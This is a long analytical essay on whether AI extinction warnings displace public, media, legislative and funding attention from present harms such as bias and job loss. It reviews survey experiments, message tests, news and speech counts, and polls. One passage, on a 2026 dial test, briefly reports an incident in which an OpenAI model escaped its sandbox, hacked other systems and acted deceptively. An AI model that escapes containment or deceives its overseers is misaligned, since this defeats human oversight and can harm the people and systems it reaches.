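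So these readers became more worried about a catastrophic danger and no less likely to expect AI to replace workers. This is only indirect evidence against crowding out, because people can expect job losses without being concerned about them. The packet also covered some present harms, since the article about Hinton's resignation included his worries about fake photographs and the jobs of paralegals and translators. That passage could have offset any distraction caused by the rest.

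### How far views about jobs can move

Hou and colleagues chose openly alarming articles partly because an earlier experiment had found that such texts work. For that experiment, three researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024. Nearly 900 of them read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI. It covered everyday harms, such as more surveillance and students who never learn to write properly. The control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

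Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how future advances in AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and the quality of people's lives. Reading about the risks lowered the average rating by 0.80 points, or 13 percent of the scale. A positive article on the same subjects raised it by half as much. Reading about the risks also lowered support for further development of AI by 0.67 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21.

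The article in this experiment was about present harms and nobody rated the danger of extinction, so the experiment doesn't test crowding out. But it helps address the worry that Hoes and Gilardi's ratings of present harms might have been too insensitive to show a change. A single page of text can evidently shift people's views about AI's effects on jobs and schools by much more than any shift Hoes and Gilardi found. If extinction narratives made those effects look trivial, answers to a question like this one should show it.

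The risk article also made people somewhat less confident that science can overcome problems without creating new ones. Affect generalization, the spread of feelings from one subject to another, could explain this, but so could ordinary reasoning, since AI is a product of science.

Worry about losing one's job is harder to change. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 Americans. They told three groups that experts expected "transformative AI", capable of doing the work of software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses, to arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group saw no forecast.

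According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the forecasts taken together increased concern about unemployment caused by technology, but earlier dates generally didn't increase it more than later ones. The forecasts didn't change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. UC Merced's press release *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) says that only the group given the year 2060 was significantly more worried than the control group, perhaps because a distant date seemed more believable. That difference could also be due to chance.

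Menon and Zhang's experiment doesn't test crowding out either, since the threat in their text is job loss itself. Its results may differ from those of the mock news article because the questions were different. People asked how AI will affect education probably have no settled answer and rely on what they have just read. When asked whether they will lose their jobs, they can draw on what they know about their employer, their skills and recent layoffs, so a sentence about expert forecasts adds little.

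If warnings about job loss barely increase people's worry about their jobs, a few headlines about extinction are unlikely to reduce it much. This makes Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion more plausible for job loss. But it isn't evidence against a finite pool of worry, because a worry that hardly responds to anything could stay the same whether or not people's total worry is limited.

### Fear, hope and support for regulation

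Johanna Roniger's master's research at Oxford varied how frightening the text was, whereas Hoes and Gilardi had kept their headlines sober. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. One focused on the danger, one emphasized promising efforts to prevent it, and one moved from fear to hope.

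The frightening article raised ratings of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Among people who read the frightening article, 9 percent gave the highest rating on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2 percent of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest rating. Readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which limited its effect.

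Roniger did not ask about bias, misinformation or jobs, so her experiment can't detect crowding out. But it suggests that Hoes and Gilardi's sober headlines were a mild version of what people encounter in public debate. If fear makes one worry displace another, a more frightening text would be a better test of both crowding out and affect generalization.

Roniger also measured support for policies. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the three did not differ significantly. In her view, the hopeful article succeeded partly because it persuaded readers that regulation would work.

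An agency of that kind could reject a biased diagnostic tool as well as a dangerous superintelligence. To that extent, people who had read about extinction supported a policy that would also help with present harms. Her other policy question was about a six-month pause in some AI development. The frightening article increased support for a pause the most, but a pause would do nothing about software that landlords and police forces already use. Critics who say that extinction warnings distract from present harms might reasonably care more about which of these policies people support than about how worried they are.

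People who worry more about AI don't always support regulating it more. Roniger notes that Republicans already saw more risk in AI than other people did but were less inclined to regulate it.

She asks readers to treat her findings with caution because she "tested too many things without robust hypotheses". A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public more aware of such risks, also pointed out that she used only one article for each tone. Something other than fear or hope, such as a particular example in an article, could therefore account for the differences.

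### A list with room for three threats

The Existential Risk Observatory published its own study before the pause letter appeared. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) reports that Alexia Georgiadis showed articles or videos about AI and extinction to 500 American and Dutch participants, in ten surveys of 50 people each. The material included a television report on Stephen Hawking's warning, a video of Elon Musk, and articles from Vox, Salon and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 percent to 20.3 percent. The study had no control group.

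This study could in principle provide evidence on the claim that fear of AI displaces concern about other dangers to humanity. Before and after reading or watching, participants named the events they thought might cause human extinction in the next hundred years. On average, 40 percent of participants added AI to their list or moved it up.

A reply in the comments under *Paper Summary* gives the wording of the question, which asked for three events in order of probability. According to the reply, more than 90 percent of people did not mention AI or robots. They typically named climate change, an asteroid strike or a pandemic.

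This question has the same flaw as other "top three" surveys, because adding AI to a full list pushes out another threat, such as asteroids, even if respondents are as worried about that threat as before. The summary reports only AI's gains, so it doesn't show which threats AI replaced.

Asking people to estimate the probability of each threat separately would have avoided the problem, but Georgiadis asked for a percentage only for AI. Her study is good evidence that a short video can make extinction by AI seem more likely, at least for a few minutes, but it doesn't test whether other threats then seem less likely or less important.

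### Newcomers and experts

How much a warning raises concern about extinction seems to depend on what people already know. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after the Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among those with little prior familiarity, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20 percent lowered it. The difference between newcomers and experts is still informative, but the percentages are weak evidence about the public because Soares co-wrote the book and the audience had chosen to come.

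*P(doom)* means a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read short pieces on safety, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They became slightly less inclined to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments in the first half of 2024. If more Americans have since heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction, the same headlines would probably affect them less today. An exact replication might then fail to raise concern about extinction, in which case it would provide little evidence about whether that concern distracts people from present harms. A replication should therefore record how familiar participants are with the subject and include a stronger text alongside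 the original headlines.

### Which message persuades best

Campaigners and pollsters test catastrophic messages to find out which theme is most likely to win support or make people act, so they compare a warning about extinction with a warning about jobs. An experiment on crowding out measures how a warning about extinction affects concern about jobs. We can learn almost nothing about crowding out from the campaigners' comparisons, because a warning about extinction could raise or lower concern about present harms whether it was the most or the least persuasive message tested.

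Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find out which messages would make them most likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling.

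Messages about jobs were the most effective overall, and messages about children were also highly effective. Messages about existential risk were the least effective overall, ranking last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method, known as maximum difference scaling, has the same trade-off as a ranking. In its simplest form, a message gains a point whenever someone picks it as the most compelling and loses one whenever someone picks it as the least. Each question adds one point and takes one away, so the scores of all 18 messages sum to zero. If better writing raised the scores of the messages about extinction, other messages, such as those about jobs, would lose points overall, even if they persuaded people as well as before. The scores also measure only how compelling the messages are relative to each other, so last place doesn't mean that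 the messages about extinction had no effect.

Wording also matters. One of the three messages on mental health, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored so badly that it pulled the theme's average down from about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the theme matters more than how a message presents it, but they tested only three messages per theme, and another writer might have made a better case about extinction.

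The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State, and they want the public to demand protection from AI's dangers, including extinction. They advise talking about jobs and children, which they say will create "policy demand" for measures against AI risks more generally. The plan relies on concern spreading from present harms to catastrophic ones, the reverse of the effect that Hoes and Gilardi report. Their message test doesn't measure whether this happens. In their focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely linked the risk with politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

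Their results do support one complaint about extinction warnings. A campaign can run only so many advertisements and meet only so many journalists, so if messages about jobs mobilize more people, using those opportunities to warn about extinction mobilizes fewer people than the campaign could have. But this would be true even if extinction warnings made no reader less concerned about anything else.

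*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a more recent message test by the opinion research firm Engagious, also recommends starting with present harms. In a dial test, members of a focus group listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel from moment to moment. Engagious held sessions with conservative and liberal men and women in late July and August 2026. It does not name a client or give the number of participants.

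The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as reasons to fear a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped the "sandbox" meant to contain it, hacked others and acted deceptively, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of this incident, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified and no longer found the danger of a future catastrophe implausible.

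The firm now recommends starting with jobs, data centers, harm to children and privacy, then moving to the Hugging Face incident, and raising catastrophe last. This resembles the reasoning described earlier, in which evidence that companies have poor control over one system makes people expect trouble from others. But the sessions can't show that talking about present harms made catastrophe more believable, because Engagious had planned from the start to begin with people's current concerns and reports no comparison with the opposite order. The second script also differed from the first in other ways, such as acknowledging that the danger sounds like science fiction and replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing.

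Participants in the first round supported all six policies in the script, including safety tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. People who already support these policies because of AI's present harms don't need a warning about extinction to persuade them. The warning might add urgency, compete with their other reasons or make no difference. We can't tell which from these sessions, because nobody heard the script without the warning.

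## Whether extinction talk has displaced present harms in public debate, funding and law

Newspapers, legislatures and foundations could give less attention and money to present harms, such as biased software, even if surveys showed that people were as worried about them as ever. Worry has no obvious fixed total, but newspaper space, committee time and foundation budgets are limited, at least in the short run, and a few people decide how to divide them. If those people become preoccupied with extinction, they can end up giving present harms a smaller share.

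Even when a calendar is fixed, time spent on extinction need not reduce the time spent on present harms, because AI can take time from other subjects. Suppose a committee spends four days a year on AI, all of them on present harms. If a third of its AI days then go to extinction, present harms keep their four days only if the total rises to six. In general, if extinction takes a share e of the attention that AI gets, the total has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − e) for present harms to lose nothing. Testing for displacement therefore requires knowing both the total attention AI gets and the share that goes to extinction.

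### Grunewald's five kinds of evidence

In 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, made the first attempt to check the claim against data. He acknowledged that he was closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics, but complained that both sides asserted their views without evidence. He looked at policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and the history of environmentalism, and considered none of them conclusive alone.

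The main policy, President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, addressed present harms including bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. It would probably have neglected them if fear of extinction had taken over. Buolamwini, who complained that month about the loss of legislative attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference that year, though introducing a bill takes far less of a legislature's time than passing one.

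Campaigners on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as quickly during and after the warnings of spring 2023 as before. Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan had sudden, large gains. Their organizations also attracted funding. The Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Grunewald noted that foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so a change in their priorities might not have been visible yet.

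The environmental parallel is less reassuring. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and burning fuel causes both pollution and climate change, yet campaigners have concentrated on the climate. Grunewald left open whether this is a case of a future danger displacing a present one. One reason for doubt is that rich countries had largely brought air pollution under control before they began to worry about the climate, and poor countries never stopped worrying about pollution.

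His most detailed test used Google searches from January 2022 onward. Let X be search interest in existential risk from AI, G interest in AI generally, and Y interest in a present harm or in someone who campaigns on it. He assumed that G influences both X and Y, and that X may influence Y as well. In its simplest form, the model is

X = dG + V

Y = bX + cG + U,

where U and V stand for all other influences. The coefficient b is the effect of extinction talk. If b is −0.3, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk lowers searches for the other topic by 0.3 standard deviations, at a given level of interest in AI. These are five of his 14 estimates, with the overall change in searches after the warnings became prominent:

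| Search topic | Estimated effect of extinction talk | 95 percent interval | Overall change in searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |

The interval includes zero for algorithmic bias and for the nine topics not in the table. Of the four clear effects, the two negative ones are for subjects and the two positive ones are for critics of extinction talk. A journalist writing about extinction may well quote Bender as a dissenter and say little about discrimination, so extinction talk could make its critics better known without doing the same for the harms they study. The evidence for this is slight, because the effect on AI ethics is small and copyright, as Grunewald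 pointed out, covers far more than AI.

The estimates are right only if U and V are unrelated, and Grunewald admitted they probably are not. If a Senate hearing covered both extinction and copyright, for example, people would search for both afterwards, and the estimates would wrongly show interest in one causing interest in the other.

### Summits and coalitions

Grunewald's strongest evidence that extinction talk crowds out present harms was the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with topics related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. He considered this weaker than the evidence against crowding out from the executive order, because a meeting of governments naturally takes up dangers that no country can handle alone. The organizers had said in advance that national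 governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with bias, misinformation and automation.

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), however, argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that the summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, another set of international talks on AI, prioritized speculative catastrophes. They describe a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers document and the risks that governments discuss. To show what governments were missing, they reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms in them into 14 categories.

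The review is good evidence that officials had plenty of research on present harms to draw on. But Domínguez Hernández and colleagues did not measure how the summit or the G7 divided their time, or whether governments had paid more attention to present harms before 2023. To show displacement, they would also need some idea of what would have happened without the fear of extinction. Britain might have held a summit on bias and jobs, with three more roundtables on present harms. It might also have held no AI summit, in which case the one roundtable on present harms would not have taken place.

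Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. He objected partly that focusing on the largest models overlooked risks from smaller, specialized ones.

Narayanan admitted that he had been wrong about extinction warnings distracting from present harms. He distinguished their effect on individual opinions from their effect on the coalitions of campaigners that influence policy, and said that the concern about coalitions had not "been borne out either". In his view, AI safety and AI ethics groups have often benefited from each other's efforts since the executive order, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

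This is plausible because a rule that makes companies test their models before release, for instance, is useful both to people who fear bioweapons and to people who fear discrimination, and each group brings supporters the other lacks. Narayanan's concession is more credible than the same opinion from someone who had always rejected the argument, but it is still a judgment about politics that is not backed by measurement.

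Some people who worry about extinction have the reverse complaint. They say the Trump administration's hostility to "AI ethics" has spread to the word "safety" and made officials unwilling to listen to them. If so, the bad reputation of AI ethics among officials has hurt efforts to prevent extinction, which could happen even if officials had time for both.

### News coverage

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a theory that AI companies talk about extinction to take newspaper space away from plagiarism and water use. He rejects the theory because independent researchers are just as worried as the companies, and because Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, years before he co-founded Anthropic. These are good reasons to think the warnings are sincere, but warnings can displace coverage of present harms whether or not they are sincere.

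Extinction has in fact taken up little of the page. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and used an AI model to sort 16,312 articles that reported negative impacts of AI. An article could fall into several categories:

| Type of risk | Percent of articles |
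|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs and political deception | 50.6 |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and bias | 32.9 |
| Cognitive, including overreliance on AI | 14.2 |
| Content safety, including child abuse material | 8.3 |
| Existential | 7.2 |
| Environmental | 1.9 |

Even if every article that mentioned existential risk had replaced one about present harms, the loss would have been only about 7 articles in 100. The real figure should be lower, because some of those articles also covered present harms. But counting articles treats a front-page story the same as a paragraph on page 20. Allaham and colleagues also combined nearly three years of news into one figure, which could hide a sharp drop in coverage of bias during a few weeks in spring 2023, when the warnings peaked. Their sample left out most articles behind paywalls.

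*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, covers six countries and uses different categories. In American articles, socioeconomic and environmental harms again came first, at 37.3 percent, while 20.0 percent were about the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. That category includes both extinction and chatbots with weak safeguards. Right-leaning outlets tended to write about extinction and left-leaning outlets about the chatbots, so the 20.0 percent figure is a poor measure of how common extinction stories were.

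*Disappointment or hype?* (2026) likewise found that three leading American newspapers emphasized everyday uses and current impacts of AI over speculative futures.

News outlets have also been giving AI more space. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets and found that AI consistently made up about a tenth of coverage from January 2025 to June 2026, far more than climate change did. This looks like the loss of attention to problems outside AI that Richards and colleagues feared. However, if extinction is still as small a part of AI news as it was up to 2024, it can't be the main reason for the gap. Climate change would be losing space to AI news in general, including stories about products, share prices and jobs.

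### Parliaments, state committees and foundations

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), the largest study of legislatures, covers 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments from January 2023 to April 2026. AI was the subject of 1.06 percent of speeches in 2023 and 1.70 percent in the first four months of 2026. Among speeches on AI, the share that dealt with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Multiplying the two shares shows that speeches on AI and work tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.19 to 0.57 percent. The share on other aspects of AI also rose, from 0.87 to 1.13 percent.

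Chueri and Törnberg did not count speeches about extinction. But AI speeches grew enough that, by the 1/(1 − e) rule, extinction could have gone from none of them to 38 percent without reducing the time spent on other AI topics. Work alone took up 34 percent in 2026, so extinction is unlikely to have come close to 38 percent. Bias or privacy could still have lost time to work, which is also a present harm.

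But politicians who talk about AI and work are often not worried about it. Of the responses they proposed, 55.2 percent were to promote AI or invest in it, 21.8 percent were to regulate or restrict it, and only 2.3 percent were to compensate people who lose out.

American state governments show a similar pattern. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 18 reports that state committees on AI had published. Of these, 44 percent mention misinformation and none mentions the danger of an AI system pursuing its own goals, so that danger can hardly have led the committees to neglect present harms. The reports did treat risks briefly and vaguely, but *Regulating AI* found that they emphasized AI's benefits instead. In these committees, and probably in many parliaments, the hope of economic gain from AI competes with concern about bias far more than the fear of extinction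 does.

There is less evidence about funding. *Mind the Gap!* (2025), an article on the division between AI safety and AI ethics research, says the charge of displacement concerns "talent, funding, and attention" but does not try to settle it. Foundations have continued to fund public-interest AI. The McGovern Foundation, for example, committed $73.5 million to 144 organizations for "AI for humanity", according to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026). The same article criticizes such programs for asking applicants to show awareness of responsible AI without making them test the systems they build, so a large grant may do little to uncover bias.

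Talent may be easier to displace than money. Foundations can raise their budgets, but a computer scientist who spends ten years studying how to control a superintelligence can't spend the same ten years auditing hiring software. Her choice reduces the work done on present harms only if she would otherwise have done that work, and she might have taken a job at a bank instead.

### American opinion in 2025 and 2026

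Fear of extinction by AI is no longer unusual in the United States. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in September 2026, 17 percent thought advanced AI would almost certainly destroy humanity eventually, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). If such fear displaces concern about present harms, that concern should have fallen as the fear spread.

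To check this, we need to compare answers to the same question from the same pollster. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found that wording affected the answers considerably, although more people were negative than positive about AI in all five.

The most direct comparison comes from YouGov, which asked Americans about both kinds of danger in March 2025 and again later that year. The share concerned that AI would end the human race rose, and the shares very concerned about specific effects of AI rose slightly. The only decline was in the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. That could mean fear of extinction displaced concern about jobs, but YouGov had asked people for a forecast rather than their level of concern, and they may have seen fewer layoffs around them than they had expected.

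Later polls show no lasting decline in fears about jobs. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71 percent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The figure was 64 percent in 2024, according to TechRadar. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of workers who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete fell from 24 percent in May 2023 to 21 percent in April 2025, then rose to 30 percent in March 2026. Gallup (2026) also reports growing concern about job losses, and a fall from 31 to 27 percent in the share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

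The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent the following summer, and Pew Research Center still found 52 percent in 2026. This plateau could mean that people reached the limit of a finite pool of worry in 2023 and have only moved their worries around since. But concern could also have kept growing without changing the result, because the survey measures only which feeling is stronger. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times.

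Present harms remain prominent in polls, though polls taken at a single time can't show a trend. In another YouGov survey, on technology in general, 41 percent of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 84 percent were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83 percent about its effect on privacy. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that AI entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey of fears for the first time. The two AI fears on the list were that it would harm the political process, in third place, and that it would hurt the economy, in seventh.

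People support both causes when pollsters let them. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize protecting workers, and about as many want it to prioritize keeping AI under human control. However, respondents did not have to give anything up to support either priority.

### Votes, lawsuits and bills

Local votes in November 2026 also suggest that extinction talk has not displaced present harms in public debate. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on November 3 Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centers in nearly all of them. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

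Some of those voters may have had larger fears. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked likely voters to choose between banning a local data center and allowing one without any rules on its AI systems, and 57 percent chose the ban. When the alternative was a data center with such rules, including retraining for workers and protections against extreme risks, only 38 percent chose the ban. The water use would presumably have been the same in both cases, so some of the opposition to data centers is to uncontrolled AI. Because the question combined extreme risks with job protection, it is impossible to tell which changed people's minds.

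The lawsuits are more clearly about present harms. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it had encouraged delusions and given dangerous medical advice, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. Two years of growing alarm about extinction evidently did not stop these officials from spending limited time and staff on the alleged present harms of chatbots.

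Critics have more reason to suspect displacement in Congress than anywhere else. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the three major proposals on frontier AI (the most advanced models) would all create a regulator able to block dangerous models. Months of negotiation over these proposals could leave less time for a law on biased hiring software. But none of them is law, and none would override stronger state laws, so states could still act on present harms.

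Individual politicians also raise both extinction and present harms. Senator Bernie Sanders warned in October 2025 that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, then proposed a moratorium on new data centers, as Chueri and Törnberg note. In September 2026 he co-sponsored a bill to ban superintelligent AI. He seems to have become concerned about extinction while remaining concerned about jobs.

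### Why both concerns can rise together

These trends don't rule out that extinction talk draws some attention away from present harms, because AI has become far more prominent for many other reasons. More people use it at work, read about layoffs or live near a planned data center. That would raise concern about both extinction and jobs even if concern about one somewhat reduced concern about the other.

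The share of Americans who expect fewer jobs rose from 64 to 71 percent, but this rise doesn't show whether extinction talk reduced or increased concern about jobs. AI's growing prominence alone might have raised the share to 75 percent, with extinction talk lowering it by 4 points. Or prominence alone might have raised it to 68 percent, with extinction talk adding 3 points through spillover. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need places or periods in which AI was equally prominent but people heard different amounts about extinction. Grunewald tried to make this comparison statistically with a search model, and the results were mixed.

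The trends count against stronger versions of the claim, such as Mollick's warning that panic about extinction would shut out subjects like jobs. By the time he gave that warning, most Americans saw at least a moderate risk of extinction, and their fears about jobs had grown too. Parliaments had also been spending a larger share of their AI debates on jobs.

But jobs are a weak test of the distraction hypothesis, because nearly every voter has a job or depends on someone who does. Wrongful arrests and biased mortgage decisions affect fewer people, many of whom have little political influence, so concern about these harms is probably easier to displace. Pollsters have published far fewer trends on them than on jobs, so a drop in concern could have gone unnoticed.

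## What the ratings suggest about how people judge extinction-level threats

In Study 3, respondents rated the impact of AI's existential risks, present harms and benefits about equally. The question probably didn't measure how good or bad people think each outcome would be, since hardly anyone believes that the end of humanity would matter about as much as a wave of layoffs or a set of new medicines.

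### Why the impact ratings came out equal

Hoes and Gilardi asked how "significant" the impact of each outcome would be, including benefits such as a cure for cancer, which can be as significant as a disaster. Someone who gives both an 8 may be rating how much the world would change, not how bad the outcome would be. An older American survey by GovAI, a research center on AI governance, used more specific wording. Its questionnaire, in *Appendix B*, defines a global risk as an event that could have a "significant negative impact" on at least 10 percent of the world's population, so respondents know that they are rating harm and roughly how widespread it has to be. If people rated extinction far above job loss when asked "how bad" instead of "how significant", the vague wording would explain why they didn't do so in Hoes and Gilardi's survey.

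The scale may also have been too short. Suppose a respondent gives 1 to a single death and adds two points whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold, so that 10 deaths get a 3 and 1,000 get a 7. By this rule, an AI failure that kills 8,000 people scores 8.8, so she answers 9. Extinction would kill about 8 billion, a million times as many, and would score nearly 21. But the scale stops at 10, and if she avoids the ends, she answers 9 again.

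Agreement with a statement can't rise much when almost everyone already agrees, as happened at the Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares found that 93 percent of their respondents agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards 96 percent did, although the median estimate of the risk had risen from 50 to 70 percent. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73 to 85 percent. If Hoes and Gilardi's ratings were limited in the same way, their data would show many 9s and 10s for all three kinds of outcome.

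Another possibility is scope insensitivity, the tendency to respond to a problem with little regard for how many it affects. *Frozen by stress*, a study of how stress affects this tendency, describes an experiment in which people who saw pandas presented in an emotional way offered about as much to save one as to save four. According to *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, feelings work like an on/off switch that images and stories can trip but numbers hardly affect.

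Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, measured the effect in pounds by asking 25 UK residents to imagine being a minister with up to £100,000 to spend on each of several flood defense projects. On average, participants gave £13,175 to save one person in Britain and roughly £76,000 to save 10,812, which is about six times as much in total but only about £7 per person. The budget limit held down the largest sums, but the amount per person had already fallen to £721 for 32 people, when few participants had reached the limit. In a brain scanner, the same participants' neural responses to headlines about Britons in danger weakened as the number of people grew, while their responses to possible losses of money increased with the amount.

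Even this much insensitivity would not make the ratings equal. If the respondent in the earlier example spread her ratings over the whole range, adding only 0.9 points for each tenfold increase, she would give 4.5 to the failure that killed 8,000 people and 9.9 to extinction. Her ratings would be equal only if her response stopped growing at some point or she reached the top of the scale. She may also not be thinking about deaths at all, because bias and job loss mostly harm people without killing them. Researchers could test whether ratings depend on the death toll by telling separate groups that an AI disaster would kill 8 million people, 800 million or everyone.

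Finally, people who doubt that something will happen may also imagine it as smaller. *Probable Cause* (Kupor, Laurin and colleagues, 2020) reports ten studies in which consumers judged less probable outcomes to be smaller, even when they had objective information about the size. People seem to assume that a probable outcome has a powerful cause, and that powerful causes have large effects. A reader who thinks an AI takeover improbable might therefore picture a smaller catastrophe. If so, the respondents who thought existential risks most likely should also have rated their impact highest, which anyone with Hoes and Gilardi's data could check. But the word "extinction" specifies the size of the disaster, while "side effects" does not, so the consumer findings may not apply.

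Vague wording easily explains why AI's benefits scored the same as extinction, and so does a short rating scale if most answers were near the top. Scope insensitivity and disbelief do not explain it, because benefits have no death toll and respondents thought them more likely than existential risks.

If participants took "impact" to mean the size of a change, the fall in Study 2 need not mean that extinction headlines made bias or job loss seem less serious. The lack of a fall in Study 3 would also be weaker evidence that extinction warnings don't distract people from present harms.

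### Whether people are more concerned about present harms

The impact ratings probably don't measure how bad people think each outcome would be, so they can't support Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that people are "much more concerned" about present harms. The likelihood ratings alone don't establish it either, because a small chance of extinction can still be worse than a smaller disaster that is certain. A 5 percent chance that AI will kill 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, 50,000 times as many as from a failure certain to kill 8,000.

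Few people decide how worried to be by multiplying a threat's likelihood by its severity, so it is better to ask them directly how concerned they are. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes an October 2025 survey in which 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 aspects of AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, job loss fourth, bias tenth and superintelligence thirteenth. Hoes and Gilardi therefore seem to have the order right, though their own ratings could not establish it.

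"Much more" is harder to justify. The average for superintelligence was still above 2, or "somewhat concerned", and many neighboring items on the list had overlapping confidence intervals, so the three-place gap in rank between bias and superintelligence may mean little. Participants also rated their concern about superintelligence, not extinction itself. Half of them read only a one-sentence definition, which mentioned possible harm to humanity, while the other half also read that a superintelligence could end all life on earth. The longer descriptions, which covered all 16 concerns, raised average concern by only 0.14 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

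### One worry about AI or two

Hoes and Gilardi's factor analysis put existential risks and present harms in separate groups. Travis M. instead found one dominant factor, which accounted for about half the variation in all 16 concerns. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48. These two findings are nearly the same fact, although he treats them as separate evidence for a general level of concern about AI. If every pair of 16 questions had a correlation of 0.48, a single factor would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48)/16, or 51 percent, of the variation.

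The two results can both be right. Suppose a survey has three questions about extinction and three about present harms. Answers to questions on the same subject have a correlation of 0.7, and answers to questions on different subjects have a correlation of 0.4. A factor's eigenvalue is the amount of variation it accounts for, where each question contributes 1. Here the two largest are

1 + 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.4 = 3.6

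1 + 2 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

The larger factor represents general concern about AI and accounts for 60 percent of the variation (an eigenvalue of 3.6 out of a total of 6). The smaller factor represents the contrast between extinction and present harms. Researchers who follow the common rule of thumb of keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 would keep both, and could report that people see two distinct kinds of risk. Yet people who worried more about one kind would still tend to worry more about the other.

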